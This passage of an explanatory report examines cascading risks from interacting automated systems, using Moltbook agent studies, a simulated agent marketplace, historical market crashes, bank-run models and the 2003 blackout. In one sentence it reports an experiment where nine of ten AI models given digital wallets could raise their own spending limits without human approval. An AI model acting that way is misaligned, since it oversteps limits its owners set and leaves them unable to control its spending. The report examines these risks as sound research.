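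*The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) examined whether people were behind these events. Most agents used software that woke them on a schedule, so an agent left to itself should post at fairly regular intervals. To measure irregularity, Li divided the standard deviation of the intervals between an agent's posts by their average. Intervals of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours give about 0.2, while intervals of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours give about 1.3. Li treated values below 0.5 as a sign of autonomy and values above 1 as a sign of human influence.

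Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3 per cent appeared autonomous, 54.8 per cent appeared human-influenced, and 29.9 per cent fell in between. None of the six widely reported episodes Li traced began with a clearly autonomous agent. Four accounts, posting within fractions of a second of each other, wrote 32 per cent of all comments. Li also cites security researchers who found that about 17,000 human accounts controlled the 1.5 million agents the platform claimed.

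Irregular timing is indirect evidence, since a technical fault can also disturb a schedule. Li's main check used a 44-hour shutdown, after which owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Agents with irregular timing returned first. This fits Li's interpretation, but it may show which owners were paying attention rather than who decided what their agents posted. *Let There Be Claws* (2026), a network study of the platform, warns that checks on whether a person or an agent ran an account were weak or absent.

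The agents also interacted very little. For *Form Without Function*, Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) collected 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments over 40 days. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) puts the number of registered agents at over two million, but Zerhoudi and colleagues found posts from only about 121,000. Of these, 91.4 per cent never returned to their own discussions. In 85.6 per cent of conversations, no reply received a reply. Agents returned another agent's attention in 3.3 per cent of cases, compared with 22 to 60 per cent on human platforms. Votes did little to separate good comments from bad, because 97.3 per cent of comments received no upvote.

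By other measures, the agents look more social. *MoltNet* (2026) followed 148,000 agents and reports that they responded strongly to social rewards and adopted and enforced the norms of particular communities, but had little real dialogue. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) found that short chains of contacts linked agents across the network, as on human platforms, but suggests that the resemblance to human exchange may be superficial. Agents can adopt a community's style by imitating the posts in front of them, without forming lasting relationships.

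Moltbook's agents could communicate openly from the start, but they never divided up work as OpenAI's agents did in July. Zerhoudi and colleagues note that the Moltbook agents had no real goals and no memory between sessions. OpenAI's agents all had the same test to pass, often ran for days and could keep notes on the board. These differences probably explain more than group size does, but the agents also ran on different models, and nobody has varied one factor at a time.

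Moltbook's agents changed their behaviour together when the platform changed their instructions. At regular intervals, they downloaded a checklist from Moltbook's server and carried it out. In early February, they wrote up to 2.2 million comments in a day. About a week later, comments fell below 10,000 a day while new posts rose to almost 149,000. In March, the daily number of posts halved. Zerhoudi and colleagues trace all three shifts to changes in the instructions. Strict limits took effect immediately, but agents ignored general advice, such as upvoting good posts, until it became a step in the checklist.

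This resembles a common shock more than coordination, because the agents all changed at once by following the same file. If many claimants' agents took their instructions from one supplier, a single edit to those instructions could change thousands of benefit claims overnight.

### A simulated market

In a market, agents have a clear purpose for contacting each other. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, a study by Microsoft, simulated one with up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, each represented by an agent. A customer's agent searched for businesses, questioned them, received offers and paid for one. The researchers calculated the customer's benefit from a purchase as

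benefit = V × F − P,

where V is the value of a suitable order, P is the price, and F is 1 if the order meets every requirement and 0 if it does not. They set V at twice the average price. If a suitable meal costs $20 on average, finding one for $18 brings a benefit of $22, while paying $15 for an unsuitable one brings a loss of $15.

The strongest models came close to the best possible total benefit when the search tool supplied the three best matches. Results were lower with an ordinary search tool, but leading models still did better than a strategy of choosing the cheapest matching menu without checking the customer's other requirements.

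When shopping, most models contacted only a few businesses, however many the search returned. When the number of results rose from 3 to 100, total benefit fell by 4.3 per cent with GPT-4o, by 44 per cent with GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting, and by 65.4 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. All the models strongly favoured the first offer they received, which made responding quickly 10 to 30 times as advantageous as making a better offer. These models are now at least a generation old, and the customers and businesses were invented.

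A bias shared by all buyers' agents can shape a market even if the agents never communicate. If they all favoured the first offer they received, sellers would gain more from answering quickly than from improving what they sell, even though no customer had asked for speed. A public body buying services through such agents could remove the advantage of speed by opening all bids together after a deadline. It would still need to check whether its agent favoured whichever bid it read first.

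## What do market crashes show about interacting algorithms?

Exchanges record every trade, so after a crash investigators can work out who sold what and when. This makes market crashes the best-documented cases of automated systems reacting to each other with real money. The programs were much simpler than AI agents, and some only calculated how much people should sell.

### October 1987: selling because prices fell

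In the 1980s, many American pension funds used a strategy called portfolio insurance, in which a computer model calculated how much of a fund should be in shares and how much in cash at each level of the market. Under these models, a fund would sell shares when prices fell and buy them when prices rose. The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), set up after the 1987 crash and led by Nicholas Brady, found that a fund following a typical model would sell more than 20 per cent of its portfolio after a 10 per cent fall in the market. Between $60 billion and $90 billion of shares was managed this way, and the amount had more than quadrupled during 1987.

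The funds' managers mostly sold index futures, contracts whose value follows a share index, because these were faster and cheaper to trade than the shares. Their sales pushed futures prices below share prices. Other traders, called index arbitrageurs, profited from such gaps by buying the cheaper futures and selling the shares, which spread the selling from the futures market in Chicago to the stock exchange in New York.

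The market first fell for ordinary reasons. On Wednesday 14 October, the government announced a larger trade deficit than expected, and members of Congress proposed ending tax benefits for corporate takeovers. By Friday evening the market was down about 10 per cent. Under their models, the insurers should have sold at least $12 billion by then, but they had sold less than $4 billion. Other traders could see that the insurers had more to sell, and some sold first, hoping to buy back at lower prices. Over the weekend, one fund's adviser told it to sell 70 per cent of its remaining shares on Monday.

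On Monday 19 October, the Dow Jones index of large American companies fell 22.6 per cent. Portfolio insurers sold $4 billion of futures, over 40 per cent of the volume excluding trades by the exchange's own market makers (traders who continually buy and sell to keep a market going). Out-of-date information added to the disorder. Many shares had not yet started trading, so the published index still included their Friday prices, which made the futures look far too cheap. Arbitrageurs sold shares because of this gap, received less than they expected, and then rushed to buy futures, which led to a brief rally.

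### The loop in numbers

Suppose bad news lowers prices by 1 per cent, which triggers sales that lower them by a further k per cent. That second fall triggers more sales in the same proportion, and so on. If k is below 1, the rounds add up as in a contained cascade, with k in place of the branching ratio, and the total fall is 1/(1 − k) per cent. At k = 0.5 that is 2 per cent, and at k = 0.9 it is 10 per cent. If k is 1 or more, the total in the model grows without limit. At k = 1.1, each round is larger than the last, and the first ten add up to about 16 per cent. A real fall stops because the sellers run out of shares, buyers appear or the exchange closes.

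The task force's figures show how k depends on the number of funds using the same rule. A typical model sold roughly 2 per cent of the portfolio for every 1 per cent fall. Assume, purely for illustration, that selling $1 billion of shares lowers the market by 0.7 per cent:

| Shares under portfolio insurance | Sales after a 1% fall | k | Total fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| $15 billion | $0.3 billion | 0.21 | 1.3% |
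| $60 billion | $1.2 billion | 0.84 | 6.3% |
| $90 billion | $1.8 billion | 1.26 | no limit |

Every fund follows the same rule in all three rows. A fund that tested the rule while few others used it would have found nothing wrong.

Buyers who respond to low prices reduce k. If automatic sales push prices down by s per cent after each 1 per cent fall, and these buyers push them up by b per cent, then k = s − b. With s at 0.84 and b at 0.5, an initial fall of 1 per cent leads to a total fall of 1.5 per cent. If the buyers leave, the total fall is 6.3 per cent, even though the sellers have not changed their behaviour.

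### How much of the 1987 crash did the loop cause?

In the *Final Report on Stock Index Futures and Cash Market Activity During October* (1988), staff of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates American futures markets, rejected the "cascade theory" that portfolio insurance and index arbitrage together drove prices down. On 19 October 1987, index arbitrage made up only about 6 per cent of trading on the New York Stock Exchange. The heaviest selling by portfolio insurers did not coincide with the steepest falls in futures prices. One group of mutual funds sold nearly three times as many shares in the first half hour as all the index arbitrageurs who reported their trades. The staff blamed a massive change in how investors saw the market.

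The timing evidence is weaker than it looks, because traders who expected the insurers to sell could sell before them. But the loop alone can't explain why prices stayed low after the automatic selling died down. The Dow fell 769 points in four trading days, recovered between a fifth and a third of that loss to settle for a time between 1,900 and 2,000, and fell again on 26 October without any reported index arbitrage. So investors probably revised their view of what shares were worth, while automatic selling made the fall faster and deeper.

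Both investigations found that portfolio insurers sold less than their models indicated. According to the CFTC staff, many firms abandoned their plans or cut the sales the plans implied. People therefore kept k below the level the formulas alone would have produced.

The selling continued on Tuesday, although the US Federal Reserve had promised before the opening to supply the financial system with the money it needed. Futures fell 27 per cent between 10 a.m. and 12.15 p.m., when the Chicago exchange suspended trading. Share prices then rose sharply for 45 minutes, but once the futures market reopened, the insurers resumed selling and the Dow lost almost 100 points in half an hour. The halt had interrupted the loop, but the insurers still had shares to sell, and only new buyers could absorb them. The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms attributes the final recovery that afternoon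 to large companies' announcements that they would buy back their own shares.

### August 2007: similar funds, no contact

Funds can also push each other into selling when the market as a whole is calm. In the second week of August 2007, several hedge funds that used computers to choose shares suffered heavy losses within days, although the main American share index rose on the first two of those days. In *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo concluded that at least one large fund had probably sold its holdings because it needed cash quickly. Other funds had chosen similar shares by similar methods, so the sale lowered the value of their holdings too.

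Borrowing turned these losses into further sales. A fund with $100 million of its own money might hold $800 million in positions, half in shares it expects to rise and half in bets that other shares will fall. If these positions lose 1.4 per cent of their total value, the fund loses about $11 million. To get back to eight times its own money, it has to close positions worth about $90 million. Closing them moves prices against every other fund with the same positions.

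Khandani and Lo could not see the funds' holdings, so they simulated a simple version of the strategy on historical prices. Without any borrowing, it lost about 7 per cent from 7 to 9 August and gained about 6 per cent on 10 August. Funds that had already sold missed this rebound, which fits forced selling better than bad news about the companies.

None of these funds had to communicate with the others or know which of them held the same shares. Each could have measured its own risk correctly on past data and still missed the main danger, which was that other funds would need to sell at the same time.

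### 6 May 2010, minute by minute

The Flash Crash of 2010 was much faster. Staff of the CFTC and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American share markets, reconstructed it in a joint report, the SEC's *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) contains an edited summary. The crash began in the E-mini, a widely traded future on the S&P 500 share index. Worries about Greek government debt had already unsettled the market that day, and by 2.30 p.m. the value of waiting orders to buy E-minis had fallen from nearly $6 billion to $2.65 billion.

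| Time in New York | Events in the E-mini market |
|---|---|
| 2.32 p.m. | A mutual fund company starts a program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion |
| 2.32 to 2.41 | High-frequency traders and others absorb the first sales; the high-frequency traders build up about 3,300 contracts |
| 2.41 to 2.44 | High-frequency traders sell about 2,000 contracts, and the price drops about 3% |
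| 2.45:13 to 2.45:27 | High-frequency traders make 49% of all trades, many with each other, but buy only about 200 contracts more than they sell; the price drops another 1.7% |
| 2.45:28 | The exchange halts trading for five seconds |
| 2.45:33 | Trading resumes; the price steadies and then rises |
| About 2.51 | The sell program finishes |

High-frequency traders use fast computer programs to buy and sell within seconds, and they avoid holding much for long. The mutual fund company's program aimed to sell an amount equal to 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading, regardless of price or time. It treated heavy trading as a sign that the market could absorb more sales. For every 1,000 contracts that the fast traders passed among themselves, it therefore sold about 90 more, even though no new outside buyer had arrived. The program sold 75,000 contracts in about 20 minutes. The company had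 once taken over five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts of a similar order, using methods that also took account of price and time.

Choosing such a program required little thought. In testimony two weeks after the crash, the CFTC chairman described how an investor picks a selling algorithm from a drop-down menu with a few clicks and caps its share of trading.

By 2.45 p.m., waiting orders to buy E-minis had shrunk to about $58 million, less than 1 per cent of the morning's level. The pause gave buyers time to return. The program sold about 35,000 contracts before the pause and the remaining 40,000 in the six minutes after it, while prices were rising. In terms of the loop, s had stayed high but b had recovered.

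Individual shares then had their own crisis. Many firms' trading systems stopped automatically when prices moved too far, so that staff could check the data. Some staff feared a catastrophe they had not heard about yet. Several firms withdrew altogether, and others switched to manual trading and could handle only a few shares. Each pause was a sensible precaution for the firm, but together they removed most of the buyers. Some orders then went through at one cent and others at $100,000. CME Group, which runs the futures exchange, notes that shares in Procter & Gamble and 3M kept falling after futures prices had begun to recover. The New York Stock Exchange had slowed trading in both shares, and orders went to other venues that may have been less liquid.

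According to preliminary figures from the SEC (2010), the S&P 500 was 4.4 per cent below the previous day's close at 2.40 p.m., 8.6 per cent below at its lowest point and 4.9 per cent below at 3 p.m. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60 per cent away from those at 2.40 p.m.

### Who caused the Flash Crash?

The joint report treats the large sale as the trigger and the interaction of several programs as the reason it did so much damage. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) tested the role of fast traders with records from more than 15,000 trading accounts. It identified 16 accounts as high-frequency traders. Together these never held more than about 4,000 contracts, far too few to absorb the sale of 75,000.

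Kirilenko and colleagues also found that the relationship between high-frequency traders' holdings and price changes was the same during the crash as on the three days before, though it changed for slower market makers. The high-frequency traders' programs therefore had not broken down in any obvious way. Behaviour that had looked harmless for three days became harmful when a very large seller arrived and other buyers left. In a 2014 version of the paper, they concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but contributed to it by trading ahead of slower participants.

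Others blame different parts of the market. The data company Nanex argued that the large seller never submitted orders that could trade immediately, and so did not push the price down directly. Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen disputed this after finding that half of the seller's orders were ordinary market orders. They argue that the usual link between futures and the matching share fund may have broken down. David Easley and his co-authors found unusually one-sided trading for hours before the crash. In 2015, American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with misleading other traders by placing large orders he intended to cancel. He pleaded guilty the next year, but he had switched off his program shortly before the steepest fall.

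These explanations can all be partly true. A thin market, misleading orders and a large sale could each have made the fall worse, and no one can rerun the day without one of them to test its effect. There is stronger evidence for the mechanism than for any single cause.

### Knight Capital: a large fault that did not spread

On 1 August 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent unintended orders to the New York Stock Exchange. According to the SEC's order against the firm, Knight had installed new code on seven of its eight servers. The eighth still contained an old, unused function, and the new orders activated it. In about 45 minutes, Knight made more than four million trades in 154 stocks and lost over $460 million. While trying to fix the problem, its staff removed the new code from the other seven servers, which activated the old function on those too.

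The fault in Knight's fast, automatic trading was ruinous for the firm, but it did not cause other firms to fail, so its branching ratio was close to zero. Knight bought some shares and sold others, so it did not push down the whole market and set off a general wave of selling. Other traders gained by taking the opposite side of its mistaken trades, and Knight's own capital absorbed most of the losses. Within days, a group of investors put $400 million into the firm.

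### How far does the comparison reach?

Speed matters for AI agents too, although a language model usually needs seconds for a decision that a trading program makes in a fraction of a millisecond. A loop is fast enough to matter if it completes several rounds before anyone can step in. In markets, those rounds may take seconds. At a benefits agency whose managers review figures once a month, a loop that takes a day per round could run 20 or 30 times between reviews.

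AI agents are also likely to adopt similar strategies. The funds of 2007 arrived at the same positions independently, and the studies of shared errors suggest that language models from different companies often make the same mistakes. Agents with the same instructions can also respond automatically to the same event, as the portfolio insurers' models did. This creates a loop only if the response causes more of whatever triggered it. If claimants' agents appeal every refusal, for example, the tribunal gets more work, but there is no loop unless the added work leads to more refusals.

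Other parts of the comparison are weaker:

- **A single price.** Thousands of programs can react to one price within the same second, which makes a crash faster. But a low price also attracts buyers. A long queue at a tribunal attracts no extra judges. Public services therefore lack one of the forces that align traders, but also one of the forces that stop a fall.
- **A venue that can halt everything.** The E-mini traded on only one exchange, so a five-second halt reached every trader in it. Shares traded in many places, and slowing one venue sent orders elsewhere. Agents acting on several agencies, banks and courts are more like the share market, usually without any body that can stop them all.
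- **Reversible actions.** Exchanges could cancel the worst trades of 2010 after closing. An agency can repay a benefit it wrongly stopped, but by then the claimant may have lost her home. Even in markets, uncertainty about which trades would be cancelled made some firms less willing to buy.
- **A lender of last resort.** In 1987, the Federal Reserve could promise as much money as the financial system needed because a central bank can create it. No institution can create trained caseworkers or hearing time overnight.

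A cascade among public services might therefore start more slowly than a crash and last much longer. The Flash Crash was mostly over in half an hour, while the tribunal in the benefits example needed more than eight years to clear its queue.

### What changes when the programs can read?

The 2010 selling program could not detect that buyers had left, because its rule used only trading volume. A language-model agent could read the price, the news and its client's reasons for selling, and then slow down or ask a person. Human managers did something similar in 1987 when they ignored their models. Agents with this ability should lower s, at least when the operator lets them depart from instructions.

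But the firms that withdrew in 2010 were also weighing context. They saw strange prices, suspected bad data or a disaster, and stopped trading. If many agents read the same signs the same way, they could all stop buying at once. With s at 0.84 and b at 0.5, a 1 per cent shock grew to 1.5 per cent. If more thoughtful sellers cut s to 0.5 and the buyers stay, the shock does not grow. If the same caution drives every buyer away, b falls to 0 and the shock grows to 2 per cent, which is worse than with the simple programs.

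Agents that can read can also react to rumours. On 20 October 1987, false reports that the Chicago futures exchange's clearing house was in trouble kept some buyers away, and futures trading fell 22 per cent from the day before. Unlike a portfolio insurance model, a language model could read such reports and might pass them on to other agents.

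## Are AI agents making the financial system less stable?

AI agents have probably not made the financial system much less stable so far, mainly because few of them trade or move large deposits without a person's approval. Central banks worry that when more of them do, traders who rely on a few similar models might all sell on the same news, and customers' agents might drain a bank within minutes.

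### What financial firms use agents for

The Singaporean broadcaster CNA reported in June 2026 that 52 per cent of financial-sector respondents to a survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance said they were actively using AI agents. This included 29 per cent of respondents whose firms were only running pilots and 23 per cent whose firms were extending their use of agents or reorganising work around them. These figures are shares of respondents, so they do not show how much money the agents control. CNA lists fraud detection, customer service and back-office work as current uses.

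Adoption is further behind in trading. In *Agents of change* (2026), a speech to central bankers, Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, but that this could change quickly. Infobae's *Grandes bancos detectaron asistentes de IA que intentan operar en cuentas* (2026) reports that Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, said in Milan on 16 November that, as far as he knew, firms did not yet use generative AI on a large scale to trade autonomously.

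Breeden said that customers' agents had so far mostly recommended purchases, leaving people to make the payment. Technology firms, payment systems and merchants are working to automate payment too, and some agents are already attempting it. Barr said that large banks had found agents trying to act in retail customers' accounts and could not verify that the agents were genuine or that the customers had consented. He named no banks and gave no numbers, so outsiders cannot tell how common this is. The agents could be fraudsters' tools or ordinary assistants whose owners had given them a password.

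AI agents already make many payments in cryptocurrency. According to BTC-ECHO's *Bankansturm in Minuten?*, the data firm Chainalysis counted more than 138 million AI-triggered transactions over x402, a payment system from the crypto exchange Coinbase. Most were tiny payments for computing power or access to AI models, too small to threaten a bank.

### The separate risk of a fall in AI shares

Financial officials often discuss the risks from AI agents together with the risk that AI companies will lose value, but the two risks have different causes. CNA's *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* reports that 87 per cent of the contacts surveyed for the Federal Reserve's November 2026 stability report named AI as a salient risk. They worried about cyberattacks, complicated financing of AI companies, and disappointing AI profits that could pull down the whole stock market, so the figure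 is poor evidence of concern about interacting agents.

Barr expects the seven largest AI companies to owe more than $800 billion by the end of 2026. Their off-balance-sheet commitments, such as data-centre leases, exceed $3 trillion. Chip makers and other large suppliers have also invested over $100 billion in AI laboratories and cloud companies, which use the money to buy chips from their investors. Barr was less worried about direct losses, since debt still pays for a limited part of the boom. But he warned that heavily indebted hedge funds might have to sell quickly and set off further sales, as TNOnline's *Fed* (2026) reports. Shortly before the European Central Bank's Financial Stability Review, due on 18 November, the bank's vice-president, Boris Vujčić, described a similar chain in which investors' withdrawals force funds to sell AI shares, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents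 Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026).

All of this could happen in a market without AI agents. Agents would matter only if they made the selling faster or more uniform.

### When traders read the news alike

Barr has warned about uniform trading since at least February 2025, when he said that generative AI could lead to herding and concentrate risk, according to InvestmentNews. That November he also said that AI systems might trade with one another in ways that increase volatility, according to Bloomberg's *Fed's Barr Calls for Guardrails as Financial Sector Adopts AI*. When he gave the warning in Milan, he described traders who use a small group of models trained on overlapping data and so respond to new information in similar ways. A shared flaw or a manipulated input can then disrupt a market more widely.

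Identical reactions are dangerous when many traders misread the news in the same direction, or when so many want to sell at once that few buyers remain. They do no harm if they are correct, because the price reaches the right level sooner.

Suppose N firms each trade the same amount after an ambiguous announcement, and each is as likely to buy as to sell. If they decide independently, most of the orders cancel out. If their decisions have a correlation of ρ, the typical gap between buying and selling (its standard deviation), as a share of all the trading, is

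√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/N).

| Correlation ρ | Typical gap with 100 firms | Typical gap with 10,000 firms |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1% |
| 0.07 | 28% | 26% |
| 0.42 | 65% | 65% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |

If 100 firms each trade $10 million and decide independently, the market typically has to absorb a $100 million gap between buy and sell orders. If their decisions have a correlation of 0.42, the typical gap is about $650 million. Adding firms shrinks the gap toward zero as a share of all trading only if they decide independently. Even at a correlation of 0.07, the typical gap stays above about a quarter of all trading, however many firms there are.

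*Agreement Overstates Evidence* measured error correlations of 0.07 and 0.42 when language models judged answers. Trading decisions may be more correlated than these errors because firms follow the same news, or less correlated because firms have different clients and holdings.

This can happen without any autonomous trading. Barr noted that more and more people take investment advice from chatbots. If a million savers ask the same model whether to sell and most follow its answer, their orders will be correlated even though each saver places their own order.

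### Do language models copy each other?

Lisa Cook, another Federal Reserve governor, said in *A Policymaker's View Of Financial Stability* (2025) that using generative AI in trading could both increase and decrease stability. The best-known evidence that it could increase stability comes from Hansen and Lee's experiment, which replaced people with language models in a classic test of herding. Marco Cipriani and Antonio Guarino had earlier run the test with finance professionals.

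In this test, an asset is worth either 0 or 100, with equal probability. Traders act one at a time. Each sees the current price, what earlier traders did, and a private, sometimes wrong signal about the asset's value. After each trade, a computer adjusts the price to reflect what the trade reveals.

Suppose the signals are right 70 per cent of the time and the price starts at 50. The first trader receives a good signal and buys, and the price rises to 70. The second trader receives a bad signal, which cancels out the good one, so the asset is worth 50 on average and the trader should sell at 70. Buying because the first trader bought would be a mistake, since the price already reflects that purchase. The same is true after any number of trades.

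Models without special instructions followed their own signals more often than the professionals did, so they were less prone to this mistake. The main exception was copying by models told to maximise profit, in a version where the price adjusts too slowly to earlier trades. This herding is rational and can move the price towards the right value, but it still makes traders act together.

The experiment tests whether traders copy each other, but Barr's main concern is that they will make the same judgement independently. Each trader in the experiment receives a separately drawn private signal, so the signals are independent. In a real market, a model's private signal is often its own reading of public news, and another firm using the same model gets the same reading.

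Suppose, in the same example, that five traders use the same model to assess an announcement. The model, which is right 70 per cent of the time, classifies it as good news, and all five buy. If the market treats their purchases as independent evidence, the price rises to 98.6. But the traders share a single piece of evidence, which justifies a price of only 70, because the asset will be worth nothing in three cases out of ten. The asset is far too expensive even though no trader copied another.

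Simulations of whole markets give a more mixed picture than the herding test. In *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, Alejandro Lopez-Lira (2025) gave language-model agents different strategies and let them trade shares with each other. Prices showed some of the sensible adjustment seen in real markets, but also bubbles. The agents followed their instructions, which told some of them to follow price trends, so Lopez-Lira had partly built in the amplification of price movements. He notes that prompts can produce correlated behaviour that affects a market's stability. This fits the exception in Hansen and Lee's work, which also depended on the instructions.

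The Bank of England is running its own tests. In April 2026, Breeden told a British parliamentary committee that the tests would focus on herding that could worsen a sell-off, according to The Star's *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026). In June she said that the Bank was working with the German central bank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements to find out which features of an agent's design cause herding, but she gave no results. She also asked whether designers could build public policy aims into agents' goals, and whether markets need an automatic halt for faulty AI models.

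### Why people run on a bank

The second route is through ordinary bank accounts. In a bank run, many customers withdraw their money at once because they fear the bank will fail. Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig explained in *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (1983) how this can destroy a bank that would otherwise have survived. Customers can withdraw at any time, but the bank has lent most of their money out for years at a time and loses money if it has to sell the loans early.

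A hypothetical bank has 1,000 customers who each deposited €1,000. It keeps €200,000 in cash and has lent €800,000. If the bank waits, borrowers will repay €880,000. If it has to sell a loan today, it gets only half of what it lent. To keep the example simple, the bank has no money of its own, and the customers who wait share whatever is left.

In a normal year, 200 customers need their money early. The bank pays them from its cash, and the other 800 share €880,000, or €1,100 each. Now suppose x more customers withdraw. To pay them, the bank has to sell loans of €2,000 per customer, which would have brought in €2,200 later. Each customer who waits then gets

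(880,000 − 2,200x)/(800 − x) euros.

This falls below €1,000 once x is more than about 67. So waiting pays better if a customer expects fewer than 267 people in total to withdraw. Otherwise, the customer does better to withdraw too, and early, because the bank has nothing left after 600 withdrawals.

Either outcome sustains itself once customers expect it. Customers who don't need cash have no reason to withdraw it if they expect calm, but if everyone expects a run, everyone should join it, even though the bank's loans are sound. A rumour can therefore be enough to start a run. Diamond and Dybvig showed that deposit insurance can prevent this, because an insured customer gets paid whatever the others do.

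### How agents would change a run

Until now, a customer has had to order each transfer. An agent could continuously monitor interest rates, watch for signs of trouble, and move money by itself. Barr said that if many customers used similar agents, runs could "unfold in minutes", with deposits leaving faster than banks can raise cash and regulators can intervene.

Agents that look for better interest rates could start a bank run even if nobody fears that the bank will fail. In the example, the bank can lose 200 customers without difficulty but is in danger once it loses 267. If a competitor raises its rate and agents move another 7 per cent of customers on the same morning, the remaining customers are better off leaving too, so an agent that reasons correctly about its owner's interests will withdraw.

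The collapse of Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian lender to technology companies, shows how fast a bank run could be before AI agents. On 8 March 2023, the bank announced that it had lost $1.8 billion selling bonds and needed new capital. The next day, customers withdrew about $42 billion, roughly a quarter of all deposits. The bank expected requests for another $100 billion on 10 March, but regulators closed it that morning. As BTC-ECHO notes, smartphone banking and social networks sped up the withdrawals considerably, but people still had to read the news, decide and order the transfers.

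How much faster agents would be depends on how much of the money they manage and how often they check. Suppose a bank can pay out 20 per cent of its deposits before it has to sell loans. A warning sign appears, and every agent moves its owner's money at its next check. If the checks are spread evenly over time, the bank runs out of cash after:

| Share of deposits that agents manage | Agents check once a day | Once an hour | Every five minutes |
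|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | cash lasts | cash lasts | cash lasts |
| 25% | 19 hours | 48 minutes | 4 minutes |
| 50% | 10 hours | 24 minutes | 2 minutes |

These numbers are illustrative and assume that no human customers join in. The share seems to matter first, because at 10 per cent agents can't exhaust the cash at any speed, although they use up half of it and may frighten other customers. Above 20 per cent, the agents' speed determines whether anyone has time to respond. A bank that needs emergency cash has to pledge assets to a central bank. Staff on both sides have to check and approve this, which they might manage in 19 hours but hardly in four minutes.

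The run on Silicon Valley Bank shows how fast deposits can leave, but the bank was unusual. Well over 90 per cent of its deposits exceeded the American insurance limit of $250,000 per customer, and many of its customers knew each other. A typical household's deposits are fully insured, and an agent that understands this has no safety reason to move them. Agents could even make runs rarer by dividing large balances among several banks so that insurance covers the full amount. But insurance does not stop an agent from moving money to earn a higher rate, and it gives little protection to companies with large balances.

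Banks also limit how much a customer can transfer in a day and may hold suspicious payments. These checks slow a run, whether people or AI agents start it. But they would make agents less useful, so banks competing for customers have a reason to relax them.

### Rules for single firms and risks between firms

Regulators' proposals so far mostly concern how each firm manages its own agents. On 10 June 2026 the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators from the major economies, published a consultation report with 12 recommended practices. The FSB warned that risks from autonomous AI can "materialise at great speed" and that agents might depart from a firm's intentions before staff notice. According to CNA, the practices include limiting what agents may do and requiring human approval for high-risk actions, such as payments above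 a certain amount. Firms might also treat agents as "synthetic employees" and subject them to some of the controls they use for staff.

None of this is binding. The consultation closed on 22 July, and the FSB planned to publish a final report later that year as part of the American presidency of the G20 group of large economies, according to Scottish Financial News' *FSB consults on sound practices for the responsible adoption of AI* (2026).

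When it presented the report, the FSB (2026) argued that responsible adoption by firms reduces risks to the stability of the whole system. This is true of faults inside a firm, such as an agent that makes unauthorised payments. It is much less clear for a run, in which every agent may be obeying its owner and every transfer may be lawful. For example, if a bank requires human approval for transfers above $10,000, then 100,000 agents can each move $9,000 without approval, and the bank loses $900 million in deposits.

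Limits also have to be placed where an agent can't change them. BTC-ECHO describes an experiment in which researchers at Cornell Tech and Yale tested ten AI models with digital wallets from Circle, which issues a cryptocurrency tied to the dollar. Nine of the models could raise their own spending limits without human approval.

Barr wants banks to verify the customer's consent for each specific action. This would slow a run to the speed at which people can confirm transfers on their phones. That would be better than a run that takes minutes, but customers acting at that speed still withdrew a quarter of Silicon Valley Bank's deposits in a day. Breeden doubts that a person can approve everything agents do, and said that existing rules "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents". The two positions are compatible if people approve only certain actions, such as moving a whole balance to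 another bank. But agents that must wait for approval during a crisis are much less useful to the customer.

Breeden put more weight on watching the system as a whole. She suggested that central banks might use AI to build a "digital twin" of the financial system, a detailed simulation for testing how firms and agents respond to each other. The simulated agents would need to be realistic, but there is so little autonomous trading that central banks have few real decisions to calibrate them on.

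### Has it happened yet?

Breeden and Barr, as the press reported his speech, both described market disturbances and bank runs caused by interacting AI agents as things that could happen. Neither cited one that investigators had traced to such agents. Breeden called cyberattacks with AI her most immediate concern for financial stability, ahead of trading and payments. The closest Barr came to describing an observed case was agents that tried to operate customers' accounts, which is a problem of identity and consent at single banks.

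Few agents can trade or move deposits alone, so the lack of a known case is only weak evidence of safety. A small case might also go unrecognised. Trading records show which account sold and when, but not necessarily that a language model recommended the sale, or that a hundred other sellers had asked the same model. Similarly, if an agent logs in to a bank account with its owner's password, its transfers look to the bank like any others.

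## What do blackouts and cloud outages show about automated systems?

Blackouts and cloud outages show that simple automatic rules can cause wide failures even when most of the equipment works as designed, and that restoring service can take much longer than repairing the original fault. Investigators or the companies involved have reconstructed four cases in detail: the North American blackout of 2003, a sudden loss of data-centre load in Virginia in 2024, the CrowdStrike software failure nine days later, and the Amazon cloud outage of 2025. They did not attribute any of these failures to a decision by an AI system.

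### August 2003: shifted load and silent alarms

On 14 August 2003, a blackout hit parts of eight American states and Ontario. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Interim Report* (2003) estimates that 50 million people lived in the affected area, which had been using 61,800 megawatts of power.

The failure began in northern Ohio, in the network of the power company FirstEnergy. At 2.14 p.m., the alarm software in its control room stopped working. Because their screens stayed on, the operators assumed that no alarms meant nothing was wrong. Between 3.05 and 3.41 p.m., three high-voltage lines switched off automatically after touching trees that had grown too tall beneath them.

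Each loss pushed current onto the remaining lines, as in Motter and Lai's model of shifted load. A line that carries more current heats up and sags closer to the trees. The first of the three lines failed at 44 per cent of its rated load, so contact with a tree caused the failure, not an overload. The second failed at 88 per cent and the third at 93 per cent.

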